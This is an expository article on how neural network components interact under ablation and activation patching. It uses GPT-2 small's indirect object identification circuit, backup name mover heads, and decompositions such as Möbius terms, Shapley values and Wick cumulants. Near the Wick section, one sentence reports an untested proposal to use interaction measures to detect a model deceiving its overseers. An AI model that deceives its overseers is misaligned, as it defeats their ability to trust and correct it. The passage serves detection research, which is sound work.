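# Interactions among neural network components and the question of modularity

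## Components, ablation and the residual stream

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work relies on ablation, which means replacing the output of a component, anything from a single neuron to a whole layer, with something uninformative. Researchers then measure how much worse the network does at some task and call this loss of performance the damage. If components worked independently, the damage from ablating several together would equal the sum of the damages from ablating each alone. The joint damage often differs from this sum, and the difference is called an interaction. Interactions bear on whether a network's computation divides into modules that a person could understand one at a time, and on whether an explanation that gives each component a single score can be correct.

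GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this answer to three attention heads, units that copy information from one place in the text to another. These three write the right name into the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that the model still favored the right name when they ablated all three heads. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score (its logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It was 2.57 in the intact model and fell by only 0.28 after the ablation.

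Ablating the three main heads does little damage because eight other heads then do much of the copying. These backup heads contribute little in the intact model, and ablating them while the main heads stay in place does a damage of 0.30. Ablating all eleven does a damage of 1.30, although the damages from ablating each head alone add up to only 0.67. For a random set of the same size, the joint damage is close to the sum. Gong and colleagues used a single sentence template, so the exact figures apply only to that setting. The small effect of losing the main heads also appears in other settings. Wang and colleagues used fifteen templates and a milder form of ablation, and found that the logit difference dropped by just 5%.

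### The residual stream

GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. This vector, called the residual stream, begins as an encoding of the token and its position. Twelve layers then act on it in turn. Each layer has twelve attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of neurons that processes each token's vector separately. Every head and every MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it.

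*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave this picture its standard form. It describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only through what they add to the stream, and whatever one component adds stays there unless a later component adds its negative.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between tokens. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a head reads the streams of the current token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of what it read to the current token's stream. It computes the weights by comparing a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it reads. The content it moves comes from a separate "value" for each of those tokens. Code usually stacks the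 results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is algebraically the same as running each head independently and summing the outputs.

### Reading a score off as a sum

At the end of the text the model turns the final vector into logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. It does so by multiplying the vector by an "unembedding" matrix that has one row per vocabulary token. Let $r$ be the final vector, $C_1, \dots, C_n$ the outputs of all the components (with the initial encoding counted as one of them), and $w_t$ the row for token $t$. Leaving normalisation out for the moment,

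$$\text{logit}_t = w_t \cdot r = w_t \cdot (C_1 + \dots + C_n) = w_t \cdot C_1 + \dots + w_t \cdot C_n .$$

The logit is a sum with one term per component. For a model with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs, *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) writes the score this way, as a projection of a strictly linear combination. Real models normalise the final vector before the unembedding, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, treat the normalisation as a fixed linear map for each input, which restores the sum up to a constant. They call each term the component's direct effect.

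This method is appealing because a single run of the model gives every component a score, without ablation, and the scores add up to the output. Without extra work, it seems to provide an additive account, meaning an explanation that gives each component one number and predicts the effect of any set of components by summing their numbers.

The eleven heads are an example of the problem. Gong and colleagues computed the direct effects on the logit difference before and after ablating the three main heads. The fourth row below is calculated by subtraction.

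| Source of the contribution | Intact model | Three main heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Three main heads | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Everything else (MLPs, initial encoding, constants) | +0.26 | +0.22 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

Both columns add up. If the scores in the middle column were fixed, ablating the main heads would leave a logit difference of about 0.05. The actual difference was 2.29, because the backup heads tripled their contribution and the remaining heads, which on balance had pushed towards the wrong name, now pushed towards the correct one. The decomposition is exact for the run in which the researcher measures it, but its scores may not hold in other runs.

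### Why the effects do not add

Each component's output depends on what it reads from the residual stream, so removing an early component changes the outputs of later ones. As a result, the effects of ablating components separately may not add up to the effect of ablating them together, even with only two components in series. Suppose head A adds 1 to the score of the right answer, and a later head B copies what A wrote and so adds 1 more. Ablating A lowers the score by 2, because B then has nothing to copy. Ablating B lowers it by 1. Ablating both lowers it by 2 rather than 3, because the contribution that passes through both heads is lost in each of the separate ablations and so is counted twice in their sum.

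The other causes are nonlinear steps, of which a transformer has three kinds.

Layer normalisation comes before every attention layer, every MLP and the final unembedding in GPT-2. It subtracts the vector's mean and divides by a scale $S$ proportional to the vector's length. Elhage and colleagues set it aside as a simplification, on the ground that it merges into the neighbouring weights up to a variable scaling. The variable scaling turns out to matter. Rushing and Nanda considered a head in the last layer with nothing after it except the final normalisation, and derived the change in the right token's logit when they ablate it:

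$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Ablation tends to shorten the vector, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and every other component's contribution grows. Take a logit of 10, a head whose direct effect of 0.5 vanishes, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The result is a fall of 0.31 where the additive account predicts 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of the compensation they observed when ablating heads on ordinary text. Its part in the eleven-head case looks smaller. When Gong and colleagues held the scales fixed, the backups kept about 80% of the growth in importance that follows the loss of the main heads.

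Attention weights pass through a softmax, which exponentiates the match scores and divides by their total so that the weights sum to one. The weight on "Mary" therefore depends on the scores of every other token, and it saturates. Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only tokens, and two earlier heads each raise the score of "Mary" by 2 relative to "John". The weight on "Mary" is 0.98 with both signals, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. Ablating one head lowers the weight by 0.10, and ablating both lowers it by 0.48. To isolate this step, Elhage and colleagues describe running the model once to record all the attention weights, then again with the weights frozen at those values. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the input tokens. Freezing removes the influence of earlier heads on where later heads attend, which gives a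 transformer much of its power.

Each MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the normalised residual stream and applies a nonlinear function (GeLU in GPT-2) that is close to zero for negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. A neuron can therefore respond when two inputs are both present and stay near zero when only one is.

### What to put in a component's place

Ablation requires a replacement value, and the choice affects the result. Zero ablation, which sets the component's output to zero, is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. It can also badly disrupt normalisation. In a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating one last-layer head could raise the correct token's score even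 where the head had been increasing it.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is lost. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". Had they averaged over the original sentences, the ablation would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every original sentence.

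Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another input, often one drawn at random, so the replacement is a value the component actually produces. Gong and colleagues compared the methods by ranking heads by the damage from ablating each one alone, then measuring how often a backup head ranked above a non-backup head. The rate was 60% for zero ablation, 69% for resampling and 75% for mean ablation, against 50% by chance. None of the methods separates the two groups well, but the rates differ enough that damages from different kinds of ablation are not interchangeable.

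### Noising and denoising

Activation patching resembles resampling but is more controlled, because the researcher chooses a second input that differs from the normal one in a single respect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that works in either direction. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the other prompt and replaces the chosen component's output with the saved value. Later layers compute as usual, and the researcher measures how the output changes. Noising puts the value from the contrasting prompt into the normal run and tests whether the component is necessary to keep the behaviour. Denoising puts the normal value into the contrasting run and tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

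Noising and denoising can give different results for the same components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that receives input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it because the other is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising just one has no effect, and denoising either one restores the behaviour. An experimenter who patches one component at a time, in only one direction, will miss A and B in one of the two cases.

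Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give the general reason. The residual stream carries information past every component, so the downstream computation always combines a patched output with an unpatched remainder. They prove that the gap between the noising and denoising effects of a component is at most the product of how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the downstream computation is. If that computation is affine (linear plus a constant), the gap is zero. In a test of subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differed by one word, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). On a task about completing a span of years, where the prompts differed more, the correlation was 0.51.

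Closely matched prompts can hide components, because patching reveals only those that respond to the difference between the prompts. If the contrasting sentence only swaps the roles of Mary and John, a name still occurs twice, so a component that registers only the repetition behaves the same way in both runs and patching misses it.

### Indirect object identification and its circuit

The task in all these examples is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model must name the recipient, which can be found by choosing the name that has appeared only once so far. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

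Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit, meaning a set of components, together with their connections, that is said to carry out one behaviour. Theirs has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

- Previous token heads (2) copy information about the first "John" to the token after it.
- Duplicate token heads (3) attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition.
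- Induction heads (4) produce a similar signal by using what the previous token heads copied.
- S-inhibition heads (4), where S stands for the subject "John", carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads (3) attend to "Mary" and raise its score. They are the three main heads of the opening example.
- Negative name mover heads (2) attend in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to.
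- Backup name mover heads (8) do little of this work until the name movers are gone.

The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which stay active throughout. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them left the model unable to do the task.

The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, or how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside their circuit, the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the performance. Redundancy weakens this test. If a model contains two identical routes to the answer and either one suffices, a circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues found that a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads was about as faithful as their full circuit. They therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness,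 which requires the circuit and the whole model to perform similarly after the same components are ablated from both.

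## What an interaction between components is

To measure the interaction between two components, a researcher runs the model four times: intact, with A ablated, with B ablated, and with both ablated. Let $Y(S)$ be the performance that remains after ablating the set $S$, usually a logit difference, and let $Y(\varnothing)$ be the performance of the intact model. The damage is $D(S) = Y(\varnothing) - Y(S)$, and the pairwise interaction is

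$$I(A,B) = D(AB) - D(A) - D(B) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(\varnothing) - Y(AB).$$

The same quantity equals $[D(AB) - D(B)] - D(A)$, the amount by which ablating B increases the damage from ablating A. It is positive when the two components back each other up and negative when one depends on the other. The formula is symmetric in A and B, so a researcher cannot use it to determine which component depends on the other.

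A and B can also be groups of components. For the three name movers and the eight backup heads of GPT-2 small, the damages that Gong and colleagues measured give an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, which is larger than the sum of the two separate damages, 0.58.

Four idealised cases show what the number measures. In each case, every component is either present (1) or ablated (0), and a fixed rule determines the output.

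| Rule | Intact | A ablated | B ablated | Both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |

In the sum, each component adds 1 whatever the other does. In the AND, the output requires both, so ablating one destroys it and ablating the other has no further effect. In the OR, either one is enough. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on their work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give the example of a classifier that detects whether a long sentence is French. Replacing one word with an English one hardly changes its output, but replacing all of them does.

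XOR ("exclusive or") outputs 1 only when exactly one of the two components is present. Ablating either one raises the output from 0 to 1, a damage of −1, and ablating both leaves it at 0. The interaction is +2, but "backup" would be a poor description because each component's effect changes sign depending on whether the other is present. A negative interaction is ambiguous too. If a later head copies an earlier head's contribution of 1, doubling it, the interaction is −1, the same as for the AND gate. But the earlier head is useful without the later one, unlike either component of an AND gate.

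### Three or more components

With three components, the joint damage may still differ from the sum of the single damages and the pairwise interactions. The remainder is the third-order interaction:

$$I(A,B,C) = D(ABC) - D(AB) - D(AC) - D(BC) + D(A) + D(B) + D(C).$$

It equals the change in the interaction between any two of the components when a researcher ablates the third. Biochemists use the same construction to study mutations in a protein, where the general name for such non-additive effects is epistasis. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, describe how it extends to any number of mutations. In terms of damage, the interaction of a set $T$ is

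$$I(T) = \sum_{R \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|R|}\, D(R),$$

where $|T|$ is the number of components in $T$. The formula adds and subtracts the damages of all the smaller groups in alternation, a procedure known as inclusion and exclusion. Mathematicians call it Möbius inversion. In game theory, where the "components" are players and the "output" is what a coalition of them earns, the result is the Harsanyi dividend: the part of a coalition's earnings that none of its smaller groups produces.

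Added together, these terms give back the joint damage exactly:

$$D(C) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq C} I(T).$$

To see why, we can substitute the definition of $I(T)$ into the right-hand side and collect the coefficients of a particular damage $D(R)$. It appears once for every set $T$ that contains $R$ and lies inside $C$, with a sign that alternates with the size of $T$. If $C$ has $k$ more components than $R$, these signs add up to $(1-1)^k$, which is zero unless $k = 0$, so only $D(C)$ remains. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove this for activation patching, and Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that no other choice of terms satisfies the identity.

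The identity holds for every network, so it is not evidence about any particular one. A set of $n$ components has $2^n - 1$ damages and the same number of terms, so the terms only rewrite the measurements. They become an explanation if nearly all are close to zero. The 26 heads of the indirect object identification circuit have 67,108,863 terms, so researchers have to estimate a selection of them.

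High-order terms can be large even when low-order terms are small, as Poelwijk and colleagues point out. Suppose three heads each copy the right name and any one of them is enough. Ablating one or two of them does no damage, but ablating all three does. The single and pairwise terms are therefore all zero and the third-order term is +1, so testing every pair would not reveal the interaction.

MacLeod and colleagues recommend ablating a whole set of components and comparing the damage with the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone, which takes less computation than measuring the interaction terms one by one. For the eleven heads, the difference is 1.30 − 0.67 = +0.63, which is the sum of all interactions of every order among them. The terms that involve both name movers and backups sum to +0.72, so the terms within the two groups must together sum to −0.09. A total near zero would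 be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the components do not interact or that large terms of opposite sign cancel.

### The order of an interaction depends on the reference state

So far every term counts from the intact network, with components taken away. A researcher can equally start from a network with everything ablated and put components back. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the components in $S$ are present. The corresponding terms are

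$$m(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T),$$

and they sum to the output in the same way. For two components, as *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) writes out, the pairwise term is the output with both present, minus the output with each alone, plus the output with neither.

A three-way AND outputs 1 only when A, B and C are all present. If all three start out ablated, restoring any one or two of them leaves the output at 0, and restoring all three raises it to 1. The only non-zero interaction term is therefore the third-order one, which equals +1.

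Starting from the intact state, ablating any one component already does a damage of 1, and so does ablating any two or all three.

| Terms | Counted from the fully ablated state | Counted from the intact state |
|---|---|---|
| Each single (3) | 0 | +1 |
| Each pair (3) | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 |
| The triple | +1 | 1 − 3 + 3 = +1 |
| Sum | +1 | 3 − 3 + 1 = +1 |

The algebra behind the table is short. Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, use the fact that a function of on/off variables can take the form of a polynomial in which each coefficient is one of these terms. With $a, b, c$ equal to 1 for present, the three-way AND is the single product $abc$. Write $a = 1 - a'$, where $a'$ equals 1 for ablated, and do the same for the others. The damage is then

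$$1 - (1-a')(1-b')(1-c') = a' + b' + c' - a'b' - a'c' - b'c' + a'b'c',$$

with seven terms in place of one. In general, each term counted from the intact state is the sum of all the terms counted from the ablated state whose sets contain it, with a minus sign for sets of even size.

Conversely, an OR has one term when counted from the intact state and a full set of alternating terms when counted from the ablated state. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) similarly proves that, for the words of a prompt, an OR interaction is an AND interaction with the masked and unmasked states swapped.

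The order of an interaction therefore depends on both the network and the reference state. One researcher who deletes heads from a working model and another who rebuilds a circuit from an ablated one can study the same three heads, disagree about whether they interact in pairs, and both be correct. The highest order with a non-zero term is the same from both starting points, so if all the terms above order one vanish from one, they also vanish from the other. The choice of starting point changes only the spread over the lower orders.

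### The output scale

Interactions also depend on how a researcher measures performance. Suppose ablating A halves a score and ablating B divides it by four, whether or not the other is ablated. An intact score of 8 then falls to 4 without A, 2 without B and 1 without both. The damages are 4, 6 and 7, so the interaction is 7 − (4 + 6) = −3. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the intact score is 3 and the others are 2, 1 and 0. The damages are then 1, 2 and 3, so the interaction is zero.

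Only one of the two scales can be free of interaction when both components matter. If the effects add, then $Y(AB) = Y(A) + Y(B) - Y(\varnothing)$. If they multiply, then $Y(AB)\,Y(\varnothing) = Y(A)\,Y(B)$. Combining the two equations gives

$$[Y(\varnothing) - Y(A)]\,[Y(\varnothing) - Y(B)] = 0,$$

so at least one component does no damage by itself. Epidemiologists know the result well: a methods guide, *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, states that when two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale or both.

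A softmax produces the same situation inside a transformer. When two heads each raise the attention score of "Mary" by 2 relative to "John", their interaction measured on the attention weight is 0.48 − 0.10 − 0.10 = +0.28, so they look like partial backups for each other. Measured on the score, each head contributes 2 and there is no interaction. The final step from logits to probabilities is also a softmax. The logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities, so effects that multiply that ratio add in the logit difference. Contributions to the residual stream also add on this scale, apart from normalisation. These are good reasons to prefer the logit difference, but an interaction in logit difference need not be an interaction in probability, or vice versa.

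In genetics, the choice of scale can determine whether an interaction is detected. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, examined about 300,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database. When height was measured in centimetres, inherited differences appeared to affect it differently in men and women (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹). On a log scale the interaction was no longer significant (p = 0.09), as expected if genetic variants change height by the same percentage in both sexes. Across 32 traits, they found 188 significant interactions with sex, 46% of which were no longer significant under some power transformation, such as a square root or a logarithm.

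Other interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of outputs. Costantino and colleagues give XOR as an example, because the effect of one factor changes sign with the other, and no such rescaling can undo that. The interactions in AND and OR gates also remain, because a component has an effect in one state of its partner and none in the other, and a strictly increasing function cannot turn no effect into some effect. For a single pair, these are the only cases that remain under every such rescaling. If each component's effect keeps its direction whatever the state of the other, some increasing rescaling makes the four outputs additive, though the same rescaling may not work for another pair.

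### Shapley values and interaction indices

Since the complete list of terms is too long to read, several methods compress it. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each component one number. It is the average damage from ablating the component, taken over every order in which a researcher could ablate the whole set one by one. Fumagalli and colleagues give an equivalent formula in terms of the interactions, which for damage is

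$$\phi(i) = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{I(T)}{|T|}.$$

Each interaction is thus split equally among its members. The Shapley value is the only way of scoring components in which the scores sum to the joint damage, components with identical roles get identical scores, a component that never changes anything gets zero, and a component's score in the sum of two games is the sum of its scores in each.

Another advantage is that it does not depend on the reference state. For the three-way AND, counting from the ablated state gives each component 1/3 of the single term. Counting from the intact state gives each component 1 from its own term, −1/2 from each of its two pairs and 1/3 from the triple, which again totals 1/3.

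Shapley values can be the same for different mechanisms. Each component scores 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 in a two-way AND, 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 in an OR, and 1/2 when the two components independently contribute 1/2 apiece. In an XOR both score zero, although ablating either one changes the output. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a total fairly among components, but it is a poor predictor of what a particular ablation will do.

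Shapley interaction indices keep more detail by stopping at a chosen order, often pairs, and redistributing all higher-order terms. The Shapley–Taylor index at order two leaves single terms unchanged and splits each higher-order term equally among the pairs it contains. Counted from the ablated state, a three-way AND becomes three pairs of 1/3 each. Counted from the intact state, each single term stays at +1 and each pair becomes −1 + 1/3 = −2/3. Both sets of terms sum to 1, but the values again depend on the reference state.

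Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare how different methods treat $f = x_1 + x_1 x_2^2$, measured from a baseline of zero. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output of 20 consists of 2 from $x_1$ alone and 18 from the interaction. The Shapley value splits the 18 equally, which gives $x_1$ a score of 11 and $x_2$ a score of 9. Integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the function along a straight line from the baseline to the input, gives 8 and 12 because $x_2$ is squared and so gets two thirds of the interaction. Applying the Shapley value a second time to its own scores, as some methods do to obtain interactions, attributes 4.5 to $x_2$ alone, though $x_2$ has no effect when $x_1$ is zero. Möbius terms avoid this because they never divide an interaction among smaller sets.

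### Averaging over backgrounds

A researcher can average over many reference states instead of choosing one. Poelwijk and colleagues compare the two approaches for mutations. One measures effects against a single "wild-type" protein, much as ablation studies measure against the intact network. The other averages the interaction between two mutations over every combination of the remaining ones. In a three-way AND, the interaction between A and B is −1 when C is present and 0 when C is removed, so the averaged interaction is −1/2. Poelwijk and colleagues liken the first approach to a Taylor expansion, which describes a function around one point, and the second to a Fourier expansion, which describes it as a whole.

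For components that are either present or ablated, the Fourier expansion codes each one as $t = -1$ when present and $t = +1$ when ablated, and then writes the damage as a sum of products of these variables. For the two-way gates this gives

$$D_{\text{AND}} = \tfrac34 + \tfrac14 t_A + \tfrac14 t_B - \tfrac14 t_A t_B, \qquad D_{\text{OR}} = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 t_A + \tfrac14 t_B + \tfrac14 t_A t_B, \qquad D_{\text{XOR}} = -\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 t_A t_B .$$

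The AND and the OR now have terms of the same size, but their product terms have opposite signs. Swapping the present and ablated states only flips the signs of odd-order terms, so the size of each term no longer depends on the reference state. The XOR has no single-component terms, which matches its Shapley scores of zero, but it does have a pairwise term, which those scores don't reflect.

Fourier terms are also easier to measure. An interaction of order ten counted from one state adds and subtracts 1,024 measurements, so if their errors are independent and equal in size, the result has an error 32 times as large as each one. A Fourier term averages over all the runs, which shrinks the error. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the Fourier form for this reason, after an earlier algorithm based on Möbius terms failed in practice because it amplified noise.

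The functional analysis of variance (ANOVA) extends the averaging to any distribution and to inputs that take more than two values. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) sets out the standard case, in which the inputs are independent. The term for a set of variables is the average output with those variables held at their actual values, minus the terms of all its smaller subsets. This is the Möbius formula applied to averages. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output, which gives the share of a network's variation that comes from interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues note that the variance does not divide this way when the inputs are dependent.

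Average effects depend on the distribution of ablations the researcher chooses. In a two-way AND, the average effect of A is the fraction of runs in which B is present. In the same network, that effect is 0.9 if the experiment ablates each component one time in ten and 0.1 if it ablates each nine times in ten. The share attributed to interaction means little unless the researcher also reports how often each component was ablated.

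### Cumulants and Wick products

ANOVA terms rest on the assumption that a researcher can vary components independently, but in a running model their values tend to vary together. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, the formal paper behind their post, adapt two tools from probability theory to this situation. They start from resample ablation.

The worked example is the product $f(x,y) = xy$. Suppose that over some set of inputs X averages 2, Y averages 3 and their covariance, the degree to which they rise and fall together, is 1. On one particular input, $x = 4$ and $y = 5$, so the output is 20. The Wick decomposition builds this number in four steps:

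- The average output over the whole set is $2 \times 3 + 1 = 7$.
- The value of $x$ is 2 above its average, which matters by $2 \times 3 = 6$ at the average $y$.
- The value of $y$ is 2 above its average, which matters by $2 \times 2 = 4$ at the average $x$.
- The remaining 3 is the interaction.

For the product $xy$, the interaction is $(x - \mathbb{E}[X])(y - \mathbb{E}[Y]) - \text{Cov}(X,Y)$. It measures how far the two values depart from their averages together, beyond what is usual for the dataset. The generalised version replaces the product with any function $f$ and subtracts averages of $f$ in the same way. The interaction is always zero for $f = x + y$, and it reduces to the ANOVA term when $X$ and $Y$ are independent.

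Cumulants answer a question about the average over all inputs. For two variables the generalised cumulant is

$$K_f(X,Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{joint}}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{separate}}[f(x,y)].$$

The left-hand average takes $x$ and $y$ from the same input, and the right-hand average takes them from two inputs drawn separately. For the product, the difference between the averages is the covariance, 7 − 6 = 1. With three variables there are five terms, one for each way of dividing the variables into groups, where variables in the same group come from the same input.

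A cumulant can be zero where a pairwise interaction is not. If the two inputs of an AND gate vary independently, drawing them jointly or separately makes no difference, so $K_f = 0$, but ablating the components still gives an interaction of −1. The cumulant detects whether the network uses a link between two values in the data, so it is nonzero only if the values are linked and the computation is not additive. MacLeod and colleagues interpret Wang and colleagues' knockout of the name movers as roughly a measurement of the cumulant between what the name movers read and what their backups read, and the result was large.

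They suggest that interactions, besides helping to explain circuits, might help to detect a model that is deceiving its overseers, though they did not test this idea. If two parts of a model do not interact on inputs that people have supervised closely, but interact strongly on a new input, the model may be producing its answer in a new way.

### One component against everything that bypasses it

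The four-run formula also applies when one of the two "components" is the rest of the network. In activation patching, the two states are the values from the normal prompt and from the contrasting prompt. Let A be the component under study and let B be everything that bypasses it, meaning the residual stream and, for an attention head, the other heads in its layer. Write $Y_{11}$ for the output when both have their normal values, $Y_{01}$ when only the component has its contrasting value, $Y_{10}$ when only the bypass does, and $Y_{00}$ when both do. The effects that the two kinds of patching measure are then

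$$\text{noising} = Y_{11} - Y_{01}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{10} - Y_{00}.$$

Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, the influence that travels through the component alone. The noising effect equals the pure indirect effect plus what they call the mediated interaction, $Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}$. The mediated interaction equals $-I(A,B)$, the negative of the interaction defined for pairs of components, so when it is negative, the component and the rest of the network back each other up.

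If either the component or its bypass is enough for the right answer (an OR), noising the component has an effect of 0, denoising it has an effect of 1, and the mediated interaction is −1. If the answer needs both (an AND), noising has an effect of 1, denoising has an effect of 0, and the mediated interaction is +1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to circuits of AND, OR and additive gates, and proves that noising and denoising both recover all of a gate's inputs only when the gate is additive.

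The idea of a mediated interaction comes from epidemiology. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) illustrates it with clownfish, which are all born male. In a group of males, one fish changes sex and produces offspring with one of the others. A female without males has no offspring, so her pure effect is zero. The group without its female has none either, so her effect within the group is the whole outcome. All of that effect is mediated interaction, because the males are needed both to supply the female and to mate with her. A transformer's residual stream has a similar double role, since it feeds a component and also carries information around it to the later layers that read the component's output.

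The size of the interaction term depends strongly on the prompts. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues paired indirect object identification sentences with versions that swapped the names, noising and denoising gave similar rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small (rank correlation 0.92). When the contrasting sentence used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For six heads in GPT-2 small, they also moved the patched value gradually from normal to contrasting, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

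Tracr compiles short pieces of code into transformer weights, and researchers use the resulting networks to test circuit-finding methods because they know the correct circuits in advance. In 99 of 129 such networks, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a mediated interaction of practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most operations never combine a component's output with anything else that the change of prompt affects. Good performance on these networks is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle interactions.

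A single number for each component still leaves out a good deal. A head may back up one component and depend on another, and the two contributions can cancel in its interaction with the rest of the network. Noising several components at once brings in the interactions among them as well. In the sign convention for pairs, the joint damage from noising a set $C$ is

$$D(C) = \sum_{A \in C} \big[\text{pure}(A) - I(A, \text{rest})\big] + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T).$$

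A researcher can obtain everything in the first sum by patching one component at a time, in both directions, but the second sum requires patching multiple components at once.

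## How interactions are estimated when there are too many to test

Measuring every pairwise interaction among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small takes 10,441 runs per prompt: one with the model intact, 144 that each ablate a single head, and 10,296 that each ablate a pair. This is feasible for a small model, but the count rises steeply with the number of heads in the model and the number ablated together.

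| Sets to ablate | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama-3.1-8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Triples | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |
| All subsets | 2.2 × 10⁴³ | 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ |

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) timed one ablation of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 120 test questions. It took about 1.7 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that speed, testing every pair of the model's attention heads would take ten days, and testing every triple would take almost ten years. Heads are fairly coarse components, and finer ones can form many more pairs. GPT-2 small, for example, has 36,864 MLP neurons, which form 679 million pairs.

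Researchers therefore estimate interactions from far fewer runs. Each method relies on an assumption about the terms it doesn't measure, and fails when the assumption is wrong.

### Comparing a group with its parts

The test that needs the fewest runs, from MacLeod and colleagues, compares the damage from ablating a set of components together with the sum of the damages from ablating each one alone. It takes $n + 2$ runs for $n$ components, but it misses interactions of opposite sign when they cancel. Suppose heads A and B back each other up, so that either is enough for one part of the answer, while C and D are both necessary for another part. Ablating A or B alone causes no damage, and ablating C or D alone causes a damage of 1. The separate damages add up to 2, and ablating all four together also causes a damage of 2, so the test gives zero although both pairs interact.

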